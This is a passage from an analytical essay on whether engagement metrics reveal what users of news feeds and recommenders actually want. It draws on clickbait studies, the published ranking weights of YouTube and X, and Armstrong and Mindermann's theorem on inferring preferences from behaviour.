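But the annotators had similar backgrounds. Islam, Islam and colleagues list six undergraduates and four graduates, all with one to three years of annotation experience, and several with expertise in clickbait or closely related research. The annotators trained together on worked examples and settled disagreements by discussion. Kappa calculated after such discussion measures how well a group reaches consensus, and even kappa calculated beforehand reflects the shared training.

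Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same written guide to annotators who have never met. If agreement stayed high, the guide would be the reason. To test for shared values, they would need varied annotators and almost no guidance. The Webis study comes closest to that, and its kappa of 0.36 is evidence against a shared sense of clickbait, at least in borderline cases. This evidence is not very strong, because the workers rated the use of a technique rather than what readers would ultimately want.

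These annotators also all labelled items for people in general, so even perfect agreement (a kappa of 1) wouldn't show that a particular user would rather not see the items she clicks on.

### Whether people click on it

If a clickbait detector works, people should at least click more on the headlines it flags than on others. *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (Molina, Sundar and colleagues, 2021) tested this in three studies. It compared ordinary headlines with seven forms that researchers associate with clickbait: questions, lists, "wh" words such as "why" and "what", demonstratives such as "this", positive superlatives, negative superlatives, and modal verbs such as "must".

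In the first study, 149 people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each saw eight headlines, one of each form and one ordinary one. Three classifiers had labelled the headlines. Participants could press "read more", "share", both or neither. The ordinary headlines got 84 presses of "read more", lists 77, "wh" headlines 74 and demonstratives 71. Modals came last with 55. The ordinary headlines did significantly better than four of the forms, and did not differ significantly from the other three. They also aroused the most curiosity, with a mean of 4.48 on a seven-point scale, against 3.51 to 4.12 for the rest.

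However, the headlines covered different subjects, which could explain the differences. One "non-clickbait" headline announced a secret deal allowing Iran to expand its "Nuke Program!", which many people would find more intriguing than Taylor Swift's crop tops.

For the second study, Molina and colleagues therefore used a single article about the Iran deal and had a former journalist write the headlines. Each of 249 participants saw one of eight headlines. The headline's form made no significant difference to clicks, shares or opinions of the headline and the story. With about 31 people per headline, the study could easily have missed a small effect. The plain version, "Secret Deal Allows Iran to Expand Nuke Program", may also have left readers as curious as the others did, because the headlines differed in wording but perhaps hardly in how much information they left out.

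The third study partly contradicted the first two. The researchers took 371 real headlines and counted their shares, comments and reactions on Facebook and their saves on Pinterest. According to three of four classifiers, headlines with demonstratives, lists or "wh" words drew more engagement than non-clickbait. However, the study did not count clicks, which can differ widely from these measures. The paper cites an analysis of Twitter in which nearly 60% of shared links were never clicked. Topic and position on the page may also have affected the engagement totals.

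The four classifiers gave the same label to only 47% of the headlines, although each was at least 90% accurate in its developers' own tests. Two had learned from human labels, and the other two from labels based on the source, so that anything from *The Wall Street Journal* counted as non-clickbait and anything from BuzzFeed as clickbait. Labelling by source makes BuzzFeed's reputation part of the definition of clickbait.

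All four classifiers agreed on 47% of the headlines, well above the roughly 20% expected if they had labelled independently at the same overall rates. The published percentages imply a kappa of about 0.5 for the two classifiers trained on human labels and about 0.2 for the worst pairs, which is roughly the range between the Webis crowd workers and the Croatian volunteers. Two companies using different classifiers would demote noticeably different sets of posts, though both could say they had reduced clickbait.

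Molina and colleagues conclude that clickbait may be too abstract a concept for current detectors, or that readers have learned to avoid it. Their experiments suggest that wording alone is a poor predictor of what people will click on. The experiments are weaker evidence about headlines that withhold the main fact, the kind Facebook's reviewers and the Spanish annotators were looking for.

### Whether reading it does harm

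Munger and colleagues studied how what they call partisan emotional clickbait affects readers. Some participants saw the headline "Trump economic policies working", and others saw "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!" Two matching headlines said the policies were not working. Everyone who saw one of these four headlines read the same article about jobs figures. The researchers had predicted that the emotional versions would increase hostility between the parties, reduce trust in online news and help people remember the facts.

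They found none of these effects among 1,608 people from Mechanical Turk or among 1,303 recruited with an eye-catching Facebook advertisement. They published their hypotheses and analysis code in advance, so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The Facebook result is less reliable, because 31% of that group dropped out when they had to click through to the article, compared with 6% on Mechanical Turk. Those who left may have included people with little experience of the internet, whom the researchers had expected clickbait to affect most.

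Munger and colleagues found that participants choosing between political headlines picked the clickbait version slightly less than half the time. They don't conclude that clickbait fails to attract readers, because their headlines appeared without a picture or a publisher's name, and because dozens of competing media companies have found the style worth adopting.

Facebook's withholding criterion wouldn't cover these headlines, since they don't leave out the news. The experiment also changed only one headline on one article, and it didn't measure whether readers were glad to have read it. Repeated exposure to such headlines might have effects that a single one doesn't, but media companies hold most of the evidence on that. Munger and colleagues relay an account from editors at *The Washington Post*, who found that headlines chosen to maximize clicks lowered the paper's traffic because they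 put off the readers most likely to open a second or third article.

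## Engagement as evidence of what people value

The *Washington Post*'s editors judged click-seeking headlines by their effect on traffic, which is a kind of engagement. Someone who defends engagement can therefore agree with most complaints about clickbait and still see no need to judge what is good for readers. On this view, clickbait is a poor way to get engagement, and a company that tracks behaviour over months will drop it for commercial reasons.

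### The argument from choice

The defence can be set out in five steps.

1. When someone picks one item and passes over others, she prefers it to them.
2. People are better off when they get what they prefer.
3. The more engagement a feed draws, the more it gives people what they prefer.
4. So the more engagement a feed draws, the better off its users are.
5. So a company can serve its users by maximising engagement, without judging what is good for them.

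Premise 1 comes from the economic theory of revealed preference. If someone takes x when she could have had y, she reveals a preference for x over y. Her choices are consistent if she never takes y at other times when x is also available. The theory seems to suit feeds well, because nobody forces users to click and they can easily scroll to the next item.

Premise 2 is also a standard view in economics. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, quote the philosopher Daniel Hausman's observation that most economists equate welfare with the satisfaction of preferences, and they find the same view predominant in the design of recommenders. The view is appealing because each person usually knows her own tastes and circumstances better than an engineer does, and because nobody has to rank opera above cat photos. According to Premise 3, a system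 that predicts clicks more accurately also shows her fewer things she doesn't want.

Using engagement as evidence can also be defended on practical grounds. Behavioural data is plentiful, and it shows what people will spend their time on, whereas a survey answer commits them to nothing and may flatter them. It is also hard to dispute, since people often can't explain their own preferences. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) compares this to knowing that one plate of nachos is better than another without knowing how one decided.

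In an online discussion, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender defended the use of engagement on practical grounds. The engineer didn't know how anyone could measure whether a recommender was aligned with its users' interests, and argued that without a measurement nobody could tell whether a change was progress. People would surely prefer Netflix's recommendations to a random selection, the engineer said, but few subscribers rate what they watch or use custom settings. The engineer asked whether, if Netflix recommended the uplifting documentaries people say they want instead of the crime shows they actually watch, and more of them cancelled, the company should conclude that they truly preferred to be without Netflix. The engineer added that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing hours, so if people pay for what they want, the company has a reason to provide it.

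This is a fair challenge, and critics of engagement rarely have an alternative measure that is as easy to collect. But a feed full of clickbait might also beat a random selection. Someone else in the discussion, who had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to too much viewing, suggested a higher standard, that users should be better off with the recommender than without it. Subscriptions are probably better evidence than clicks, because subscribers have already seen what they are paying for. Still, a subscription that renews automatically continues even when the subscriber has forgotten about it. The engineer has applied premise 1 to a slower decision than clicking, but the premise still needs a defence.

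### Habit, ignorance, menus and defaults

Morewedge and colleagues contrast revealed preferences with *normative preferences*, their term for what a user rationally prefers. They argue that designers wrongly assume the two are the same.

People can engage with something out of habit without valuing it. Most smokers want to quit, even though their purchases suggest a preference for cigarettes. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, participants used the site 22% less and reported greater wellbeing, which suggests that some of their earlier visits were habitual. They may instead have learned that they missed Facebook less than they expected. In either case, a count of their earlier visits would have overstated how much they wanted to be there.

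Ignorance is a particular problem when clicks are used as evidence of what people value, because readers click before they have seen the article. Someone who opens "Your tap water is poisoning you" shows at most that she wants the article she expects, which is different from the one she gets. Viewing time is less affected because after ten minutes a viewer knows roughly what a video is like, though she may still be waiting for an answer that never comes.

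A choice also reveals a preference only among the available options. Recommenders need many observations to predict well, so they tend to favour items that are already popular. According to Morewedge and colleagues, a system without considerable engineering would recommend *Harry Potter* even to readers of *Mastering the Art of French Cooking*. People's choices also depend on their state of mind. Someone may value learning about the climate but read about sport after work because that is all she can manage, because her friends talk about sport, or because she doubts she understands climate science. If she were offered a clearer article about the climate, she might read that instead, even though her values were the same.

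Sometimes the choices come from several people. Milano and colleagues give the example of a family that may share a Netflix account. The system then attributes to a single user a set of preferences that no family member has, and satisfying them doesn't directly make any one person better off.

Defaults can reverse what an algorithm would infer about people's preferences. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of retirement saving, where people save more when deductions come automatically out of future raises than when they reduce present income. An algorithm with data from only the first arrangement would infer that people prefer to save more, while data from only the second would lead it to infer that they prefer to save little. Autoplay has a similar effect on video sites because it adds watch time from people who wouldn't have pressed play.

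Behaviour can still be evidence of what people value. Morewedge and colleagues accept that it may reflect normative preferences in many cases, and a company can correct for some of the distortions, for instance by discounting minutes that follow autoplay. But someone has to decide which circumstances disqualify a choice as evidence. Tiredness after work might be a distortion that hides what the reader values, or it might be a good reason to read about sport. Her clicks are the same in either case, so they can't show which is true. The theorem in the next section concerns this difficulty.

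### More engagement without any mistakes

Premise 3 can fail even if users are fully informed and have perfect self-control. For example, if the headline about Argentina's unofficial dollar gives the price, a reader who wants only the price has no reason to click. If the site moves the price into the article, the same reader will click, because one click is little effort for something she wants. Engagement rises, but she has to do more to get the same fact. Her click shows that she prefers learning the price to not learning it, but not which headline she prefers, because nobody offered her a choice between the two.

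Dating sites provide another example. Milano and colleagues note that a user who meets a perfect match will probably leave, so the best recommendation may be worth less to the platform than a mediocre one. The user's engagement would then end because the site had given her what she most wanted.

In both examples, users choose between items within a service, but the argument depends on a comparison between whole services or whole feeds. A company that tests two rankings on two groups of people learns which group clicks more, but neither group has chosen its ranking. X comes closer to offering a choice because its users can switch from the algorithmic For You feed to a feed of accounts they follow. But Kumari reports that the app opens on For You, so people may stay there because it is the default.

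### What preference has to do with welfare

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) say that the research literature mostly describes recommenders as estimating what users prefer and then finding good items for them. This description amounts to a moral justification, because it implies that recommenders are good insofar as they improve welfare and that welfare consists in satisfied preferences. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Most of the research, they say, alludes vaguely to old economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They also question whether recommenders have any genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

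Such an account is necessary because "prefer" is ambiguous, and the argument works only if the word has the same meaning in both premises. In a behavioural sense, to prefer x is to be disposed to choose it. Premise 1 is then close to true by definition, but premise 2 loses its support, because a smoker's reaching for a cigarette doesn't show that it benefits him. In a second sense, to prefer x is to judge it better, all things considered. Premise 2 is then more plausible, but premise 1 becomes an empirical claim about every click, and habit, ignorance and defaults all count against it.

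Even people's considered judgements aren't always about their own good. The reader of the furious post about the hospital may think that, all things considered, it is better to know about the closure, even if knowing makes her more miserable. She then has what she prefers, but it isn't obvious that she is better off.

Khosrowi and Beck argue that the usual justification for engagement-based feeds doesn't establish that they benefit people, and propose that computer scientists work with other disciplines to supply a better justification. Their criticism applies to most, but not all, of the field, and it doesn't imply that these feeds make people worse off.

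Morewedge and colleagues suggest ways to find where behaviour and normative preferences diverge. Researchers can compare people's quick choices with their more deliberate ones. For example, one audit of Facebook found that an algorithm trained on what people read in their feeds showed more bias against outsiders than one trained on whom they added as friends. Companies could also observe behaviour over longer periods, combine behavioural data with stated preferences, or train systems on people who decide better or are in a desirable state, such as safer drivers and happier users.

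These methods produce useful evidence, but they still depend on a value judgement. A company that trains its system on happier users has decided that happiness is a mark of good choices. Almost everyone would agree that a system should learn from safer drivers. The standard for a feed is harder to choose, since a cheerful user who avoids all news about the hospital isn't clearly a better example to learn from than a worried one who reads it. Morewedge and colleagues don't want stated preferences to replace behaviour completely. They ask for a balance between what people want now and what they think they should want, and someone would still have to decide where that balance lies.

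### The reply from welfare economics

Before Khosrowi and Beck made their case, Milano and colleagues considered similar objections and offered a partial defence of recommenders. They adopt the framework of welfare economics because designers already work within it, and say they aren't endorsing it as the correct moral theory. They extend it beyond users to the providers of items, the platform itself, and society.

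This extension answers the complaint that engagement hides whose interests a feed serves. Online shops often rank less popular products higher so that they don't go unsold. If the model is supposed to serve only the shopper, this looks like an unexplained bias. A model with several stakeholders includes the shop's interest explicitly, so people can ask how much weight it deserves. Milano and colleagues admit that comparing such different groups' interests is difficult, but reply that the same difficulty exists, and is hidden, in systems said to consider only users.

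The harder objection concerns *dirty preferences*, economists' term for preferences that rest on mistakes or conflict with a person's other aims. Milano and colleagues give the example of someone whose behaviour shows a preference for sugary snacks over fruit. Recommending snacks may damage her health, which they say she also cares about, "or ought to". Recommending fruit serves another of her own preferences if she does care about her health, but applies someone else's standard if she only ought to.

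Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of nudging, propose arranging options so that people tend to pick what they would prefer if they had the facts right. Milano and colleagues report the objection that this is paternalistic and assumes people have a consistent set of "laundered" preferences beneath their flawed ones. They doubt that recommenders can find such preferences. Hausman's methods require comparing how a person chooses when the same options are presented differently, and knowing her background and abilities. A large platform may be better able to make these comparisons than they suggest, since it constantly runs experiments on its layout, but it usually knows much less about why a particular person chose as she did.

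Their defence is that every way of arranging options influences choice, and that nobody could cope with millions of items unaided. They conclude that companies should audit and monitor the influence, and explain recommendations so that people can use the system for their own purposes. This is a good reason to keep recommenders, but it doesn't support the argument from choice. Milano and colleagues expect systems to pick up dirty preferences and want auditors to minimise the damage, so the auditors need a standard for deciding which preferences are dirty. Explanations may help users apply their own standards if they read them, but the Netflix engineer's experience with custom settings isn't encouraging.

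### YouTube from clicks to satisfaction

Even if all the premises were true, a company would still have to decide which behaviour to count, because different kinds of engagement favour different items. YouTube, for example, moved from clicks to watch time in 2012. It later added signs of satisfaction, including survey ratings, and trained a model to predict how viewers who had not received a survey would answer.

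Some invented figures illustrate how much these choices matter. In this example, YouTube shows each of four videos to 1,000 people, and satisfied viewers (those who rate a video highly) watch for as long as other viewers.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Share of viewers satisfied | Minutes from satisfied viewers | Satisfied viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video with a teasing thumbnail | 120 | 1 | 120 | 20% | 24 | 24 |
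| Angry commentary | 80 | 10 | 800 | 30% | 240 | 24 |
| Documentary | 50 | 8 | 400 | 80% | 320 | 40 |
| Guide to fixing a tap | 60 | 2 | 120 | 95% | 114 | 57 |

Which video ranks first depends on what the company counts. The one with the teasing thumbnail gets the most clicks, the angry commentary gets the most total minutes, the documentary gets the most minutes from satisfied viewers, and the repair guide satisfies the most people.

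The move from clicks to watch time therefore benefits videos that hold attention, however they do it. This is an improvement if people leave when a video stops being worth their time, which is doubtful for someone who watches an argument until two in the morning. Watch time also penalises short videos. If the maker of the repair guide stretched it to six minutes, its total watch time would triple as long as people stayed to the end, though they would learn nothing more about the tap.

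Satisfaction ratings favor videos that people are willing to praise when asked. To treat that as progress, YouTube has to assume that a viewer's rating should count for more than her decision to keep watching, and that people who answer surveys represent those who don't well enough. Both assumptions may be correct, but premise 1 doesn't support the first, because the viewer of the angry commentary chose to watch all ten minutes.

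### X's published weights

X's August 2026 release shows such choices in more detail. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty separate predictions for each post. The table combines the viewing-time figure from that source with the weights that Social Media Today reported.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
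| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights change often. For the 2023 release, *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives a reply weight of 13.5 instead of 27, presumably from an updated file. According to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, an earlier release in 2026 appeared to leave the weights out, so outsiders couldn't see why some posts ranked so high. The weights also compensate for how rare an action is, so a lower weight doesn't prove that X now values replies less.

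The weight on copied links favors posts that people want to pass on. This is an improvement for users if people copy links to posts they think are worth someone else's time, though people also share posts to mock them. The weight may also serve the company. Social Media Today concludes that X wants people to share its posts elsewhere, which in Milano and colleagues' framework would be an interest of the platform. X's owner, Elon Musk, has named "unregretted user-seconds" as the goal, but viewing time has a small positive weight per second whether or not the viewer later regrets it.

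Replies are the clearest example of how an engagement signal can mislead. Epstein and colleagues found the mismatch between feeds and values in data from 715 American users, who answered a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed, and that users were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with. Replies made up less than 7% of interactions but had a large weight, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. This is good evidence that engagement differs from agreement, but weaker evidence that users are worse off, because someone who values tolerance may want to know what intolerant people are posting. Epstein also warns that a feed ranked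 by people's stated values could echo their tastes.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the study was out of date. He said that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. X had since raised the weight for friends' posts, he said, and he claimed that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Engadget's writer doubted this claim, based on a single feed. Bier called the weight increase a 15-fold boost, but the published code adds 15 to the base weight of 5, and only for original posts by the viewer's mutual followers.

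If replying to a post simply meant wanting more like it, X would have had nothing to fix. The change benefits friends' posts that the viewer is likely to answer. It is an improvement if replies to friends are mostly conversation and replies to strangers are more often angry, which seems plausible on average. But suppose there are two posts, again with invented figures. The first is a photo of a garden, with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. The second insults the viewer's profession, and has a 1% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance that she taps "not interested".

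If she follows the authors but they don't follow her, and no other predictions matter, the scores are:

garden = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 5 = 0.075

insult = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 5 − 0.001 × 43 = 0.062

The garden ranks first because of the penalty for "not interested". If both authors are friends and the reply weight is 20, the insult ranks first instead, with a score of 0.362 against 0.150 for the garden. The order changes even though the predictions are the same, because the formula gives an angry reply to a friend the same weight as a kind one.

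## Why behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from their mistakes

An observer can't tell what the tired reader of sport news prefers without knowing how closely her reading follows her preferences, and her reading is also the main evidence for that. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of recorded behaviour is enough on its own to determine both a person's preferences and how closely their behaviour follows them.

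Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning write programs that infer people's goals from their behaviour. Most of these programs assume that people choose the best option, or that they are *noisily rational*, choosing better options more often and making only random errors. But many human errors are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019), a paper in this field, gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A program that allows only for random errors can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

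### Policies, rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three mathematical objects.

- A *policy*, π, gives the action she takes in every situation. A situation can include her history, so "click unless the last two articles were disappointing" is a policy.
- A *reward function*, R, gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, which represents how much she wants it.
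- A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all her skill, ignorance, forgetfulness and bias.

A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π when p(R) = π, meaning that someone who has goals R and pursues them in the way p describes would do exactly what the observed person does. The planner p also specifies what that person would do if she had quite different goals, which nobody can observe.

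The theorem assumes that the observer knows π completely. For a feed, that would mean knowing whether the user would click on each possible headline, at any hour and in any layout. Collecting more behavioural data would therefore not remove the difficulty.

Amin and Singh had already distinguished two other kinds of ambiguity, *representational* and *experimental*, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Representational ambiguity arises because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which action is best. It is harmless because the person's order of preference stays the same. Experimental ambiguity arises when an observer has seen someone in too few settings, and observing them in more settings can remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind, which arises when people make mistakes and which more settings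 may not remove.

### Every reward function fits every policy

**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

The second half of the theorem is that for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π. This is true by the definition of "can produce". An observer can also begin with any reward function, including one on which the reader hates everything she clicks on, and find a planner that explains her behaviour perfectly.

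A small invented example shows why a click alone can't separate what a reader wants from their mistakes. Suppose the reader only ever sees a coy headline, can either click or skip it, and either likes or dislikes clicking on such headlines. A planner picks one action for each of these two possible rewards, so there are four possible planners.

| Planner | Action if she likes clicking | Action if she dislikes clicking |
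|---|---|---|
| Takes the best action | click | skip |
| Takes the worst action | skip | click |
| Always clicks | click | click |
| Always skips | skip | skip |

When she clicks, the observer can rule out four of the eight combinations of planner and reward. She likes clicking in two of the remaining four and dislikes it in the other two. If the observer thought all eight equally likely beforehand, the odds that she likes clicking are still even.

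Now suppose the observer is 70% confident that she takes the best action and gives each of the other planners 10%. The probability of a click is then 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 if she likes clicking and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 if she doesn't, so the click raises the probability that she likes it from 50% to 80%. It has become good evidence, but only because of the assumption about her planner. An observer who gave the 70% to "takes the worst action" would conclude from the same click that she probably dislikes it. In general,

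probability of π given R = sum over planners of (probability of π given R and p × probability of p)

and nobody can calculate this without first deciding how likely each planner is.

### How much a wrong guess could cost

A recommender that acts on the wrong reward function might still do reasonably well, if most plausible reward functions favoured similar items. Armstrong and Mindermann show that there is no such guarantee. Let σ be the system's own policy, V(σ, R) the total reward it can expect to produce from its starting situation, and V*(R) the most that any policy could produce. The *regret* of σ is what the person loses because the system didn't follow the best policy:

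Reg(σ, R) = V*(R) − V(σ, R)

Then for every σ,

max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R)

Whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most that any system could lose under any reward function. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst policies, and let D be that gap. If the system's policy σ falls short of the best policy by x under R, then it falls short by D − x under −R, where the worst policy becomes the best. The two shortfalls add up to D, so at least one is D/2 or more.

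This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't imply that large losses are likely. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved it in 2017 for systems that receive a corrupted reward signal. One referee pointed this out in the published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) and recommended that the paper put more emphasis on its result about simplicity.

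### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Theorem 1 is easy to prove because it allows absurd planners. It resembles the many *no-free-lunch theorems* in machine learning, which show that learning is impossible without assumptions. Researchers usually get around these theorems with Occam's razor, the assumption that simple explanations are more likely. One might expect this assumption to exclude a planner that ignores its owner's goals, since such a planner looks contrived.

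Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs.

| Planner | Reward function | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |
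| Indifferent: follows π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

All three pairs are compatible with π. In the greedy pair, only the action that π takes in each situation has a reward of 1, so the greedy planner takes it. In the anti-greedy pair, only that action has a reward of −1, so the anti-greedy planner, which seeks the lowest reward, also takes it. The indifferent planner follows π by definition.

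The degenerate pairs are also among the simplest explanations, however complicated the person is. A program for any compatible pair (p, R) needs only one more instruction, to apply p to R, to produce π. A few more lines turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy planner, these lines loop through the actions and keep the one with the highest score. If the simplest compatible pair took a million bits and the extra lines took 300, no degenerate pair would need more than 1,000,300.

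One could exclude those three by hand, but reversing signs causes a further problem. Suppose (p, R) is a sensible account of someone's goals and biases. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair describes someone who wants the exact opposite and whose every choice works against getting it. It predicts the same behaviour as the original pair in every situation, and its description is only a couple of minus signs longer.

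Under the usual simplicity assumption, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. A couple of extra minus signs might therefore be enough to decide between the pairs, but it isn't clear that the sensible pair is the shorter one. A program that lists benefits and looks for the maximum is about as long as one that lists costs and looks for the minimum, so small details of the programming language would determine which is shorter.

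A more general weakness in the argument is that it depends on the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that in a contrived language the sensible pair could have the one-character name "0", while everything else took pages to describe. They therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that build the degenerate pairs are short, within some constant *c*. One referee objected that *c* might be large, in which case a huge number of pairs would count as being among the simplest. This is a fair criticism of how much the formal result establishes, but it doesn't show that Occam's razor can find the right pair, because someone would have to know which pair is right to design a language in which that pair is short.

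Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting slow programs as complex penalises the greedy pair, which has to run π once for each available action, but not the indifferent pair, which takes no longer than π itself. Requiring a simple reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero, while requiring a simple planner favours the other two.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair would have to specify how biased someone is in every situation, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also depend on whose judgement of rationality it followed, since such judgements differ between cultures and change when someone hears a new argument. People have looked for a simple theory of rationality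 for thousands of years without finding one.

These reasons show that a sensible account is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the alternatives, as the conjecture requires. If her behaviour does come from goals and biases, the shortest program for π might work by applying those biases to those goals, and then the sensible pair would be about as simple as any other. Critics also object that the argument seems to prove too much, since someone could "explain" the history of the universe in the same way, with a law of nature that merely lists every event. But a physicist can test proposed laws by their predictions in new experiments, whereas here the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation and must still decide which parts of that behaviour to call mistakes. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

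### The reader who comes back

A reader clicks on a teasing headline, leaves the article within seconds, and clicks on a similar headline the next day. Her behaviour has at least three possible explanations: she enjoys clicking on such headlines, she keeps being fooled by them, or she does not care. In each case, let both skipping the headline and staying with the article have a reward of 0.

| Reading | Reward for clicking | Reward for leaving | Planner |
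|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the chase | 1 | 1 | Takes the better action each time |
| Keeps being fooled | −1 | 1 | Takes the worse action at the headline, because she expects a better article, and the better action once she has seen it |
| Does not care | 0 | 0 | Clicks on coy headlines and leaves quickly, whatever the rewards |

"Enjoys the chase" corresponds to the greedy pair, and "does not care" to the indifferent pair. "Keeps being fooled" is milder than the anti-greedy pair, under which leaving would also be a mistake for her.

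Each reading predicts that she will click and quickly leave on every visit. After 300 such visits, a site can predict the next one very confidently, but it has no more reason to prefer one reading than it had after the first. The right feed still depends on which reading is correct. The site should show her more coy headlines if she enjoys the chase, and fewer if she keeps being fooled. If she doesn't care, the site may as well choose headlines that suit someone else.

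An experiment doesn't settle the question either. Suppose the site puts the missing fact into the headline and she stops clicking. She may have enjoyed clicking to find out the fact, which the headline now gives away. She may have kept being fooled about what the articles contained, and can now see what she would get. Or she may have been clicking out of habit, and the wording that triggered the habit is gone. If she had kept clicking, an observer could have fitted a planner to that behaviour too.

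Concluding from 300 visits that she was not fooled requires an assumption about her planner, such as that people learn from disappointment. That assumption may be true, and an observer who accepts it can treat the visits as strong evidence against the "fooled" reading. An observer who thinks that curiosity overrides memory will give them much less weight. More data can be very useful once an assumption connects clicks to wants.

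Indifference is especially hard to confirm from behaviour. Amin and Singh point out that someone with no preferences may behave in any way, including exactly like someone with strong preferences. A method that always recognised indifference would therefore misjudge some people who do care.

### How people understand each other anyway

People routinely work out what others want, often from much less evidence than a platform has, which needs explaining if behaviour doesn't reveal preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that they didn't get from observation. For example, someone who sees a friend walk into a glass door assumes it was an accident. That judgement relies on normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

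This explains why people agree in their judgements of one another, but not why those judgements are right, since people could all share the same mistake. People usually check such a judgement by asking the person it is about, so a critic might say that the theorem ignores the best evidence, which is what people say about themselves.

The formal reply is that speaking is also behaviour. A complete policy includes the answers the returning reader would give to every question, so Theorem 1 applies to those answers too. If she says "I hate these headlines", she may be sincere, embarrassed about something she enjoys, or repeating what her friends say. This reply is correct but has limited practical force, because most people would accept that someone usually means what she says about her own wishes. On that assumption, her complaint is evidence that she keeps being fooled. Like her clicks, her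 answer is useful once someone has decided how far to trust it.

The process that produces behaviour might also provide evidence of what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who has been betting so confidently that he may have a better one. Alice stays in. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the engineer would have to assume that a variable labelled "cards" represents cards, and brains have no such labels. Neuroscience might one day provide better evidence than clicks do, but someone would still have to interpret it.

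The theorem therefore excludes only inference without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions plus enough data will be sufficient. Some assumptions would be more controversial than others. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give the example of assuming that a red-faced person shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Few people would object to building that into a recommender. Another of their examples is that moral values matter more than tastes. A feed that followed this rule might replace celebrity gossip with news about famine for anyone who thinks famine is the more important subject, and many of those people would object.

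### The comparison with Hume

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that we cannot conclude what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. Armstrong and Mindermann consider their theorem an instance of this problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought".

To call some of a person's behaviour a mistake, an observer needs a standard of what she should have done given her goals. π contains no such standard, and observing more behaviour doesn't supply one. The comparison with Hume's gap is apt in this respect, because adding more facts doesn't bridge that gap either.

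But if what someone wants is a fact about her psychology, the theorem's problem of inferring wants from behaviour resembles an ordinary one in science, where different hidden causes can produce the same observations. A doctor who can't tell from a cough which of two infections a patient has isn't facing Hume's problem. Hume's gap would remain even if everyone knew exactly what the returning reader wanted, because it wouldn't follow that the site ought to give it to her.

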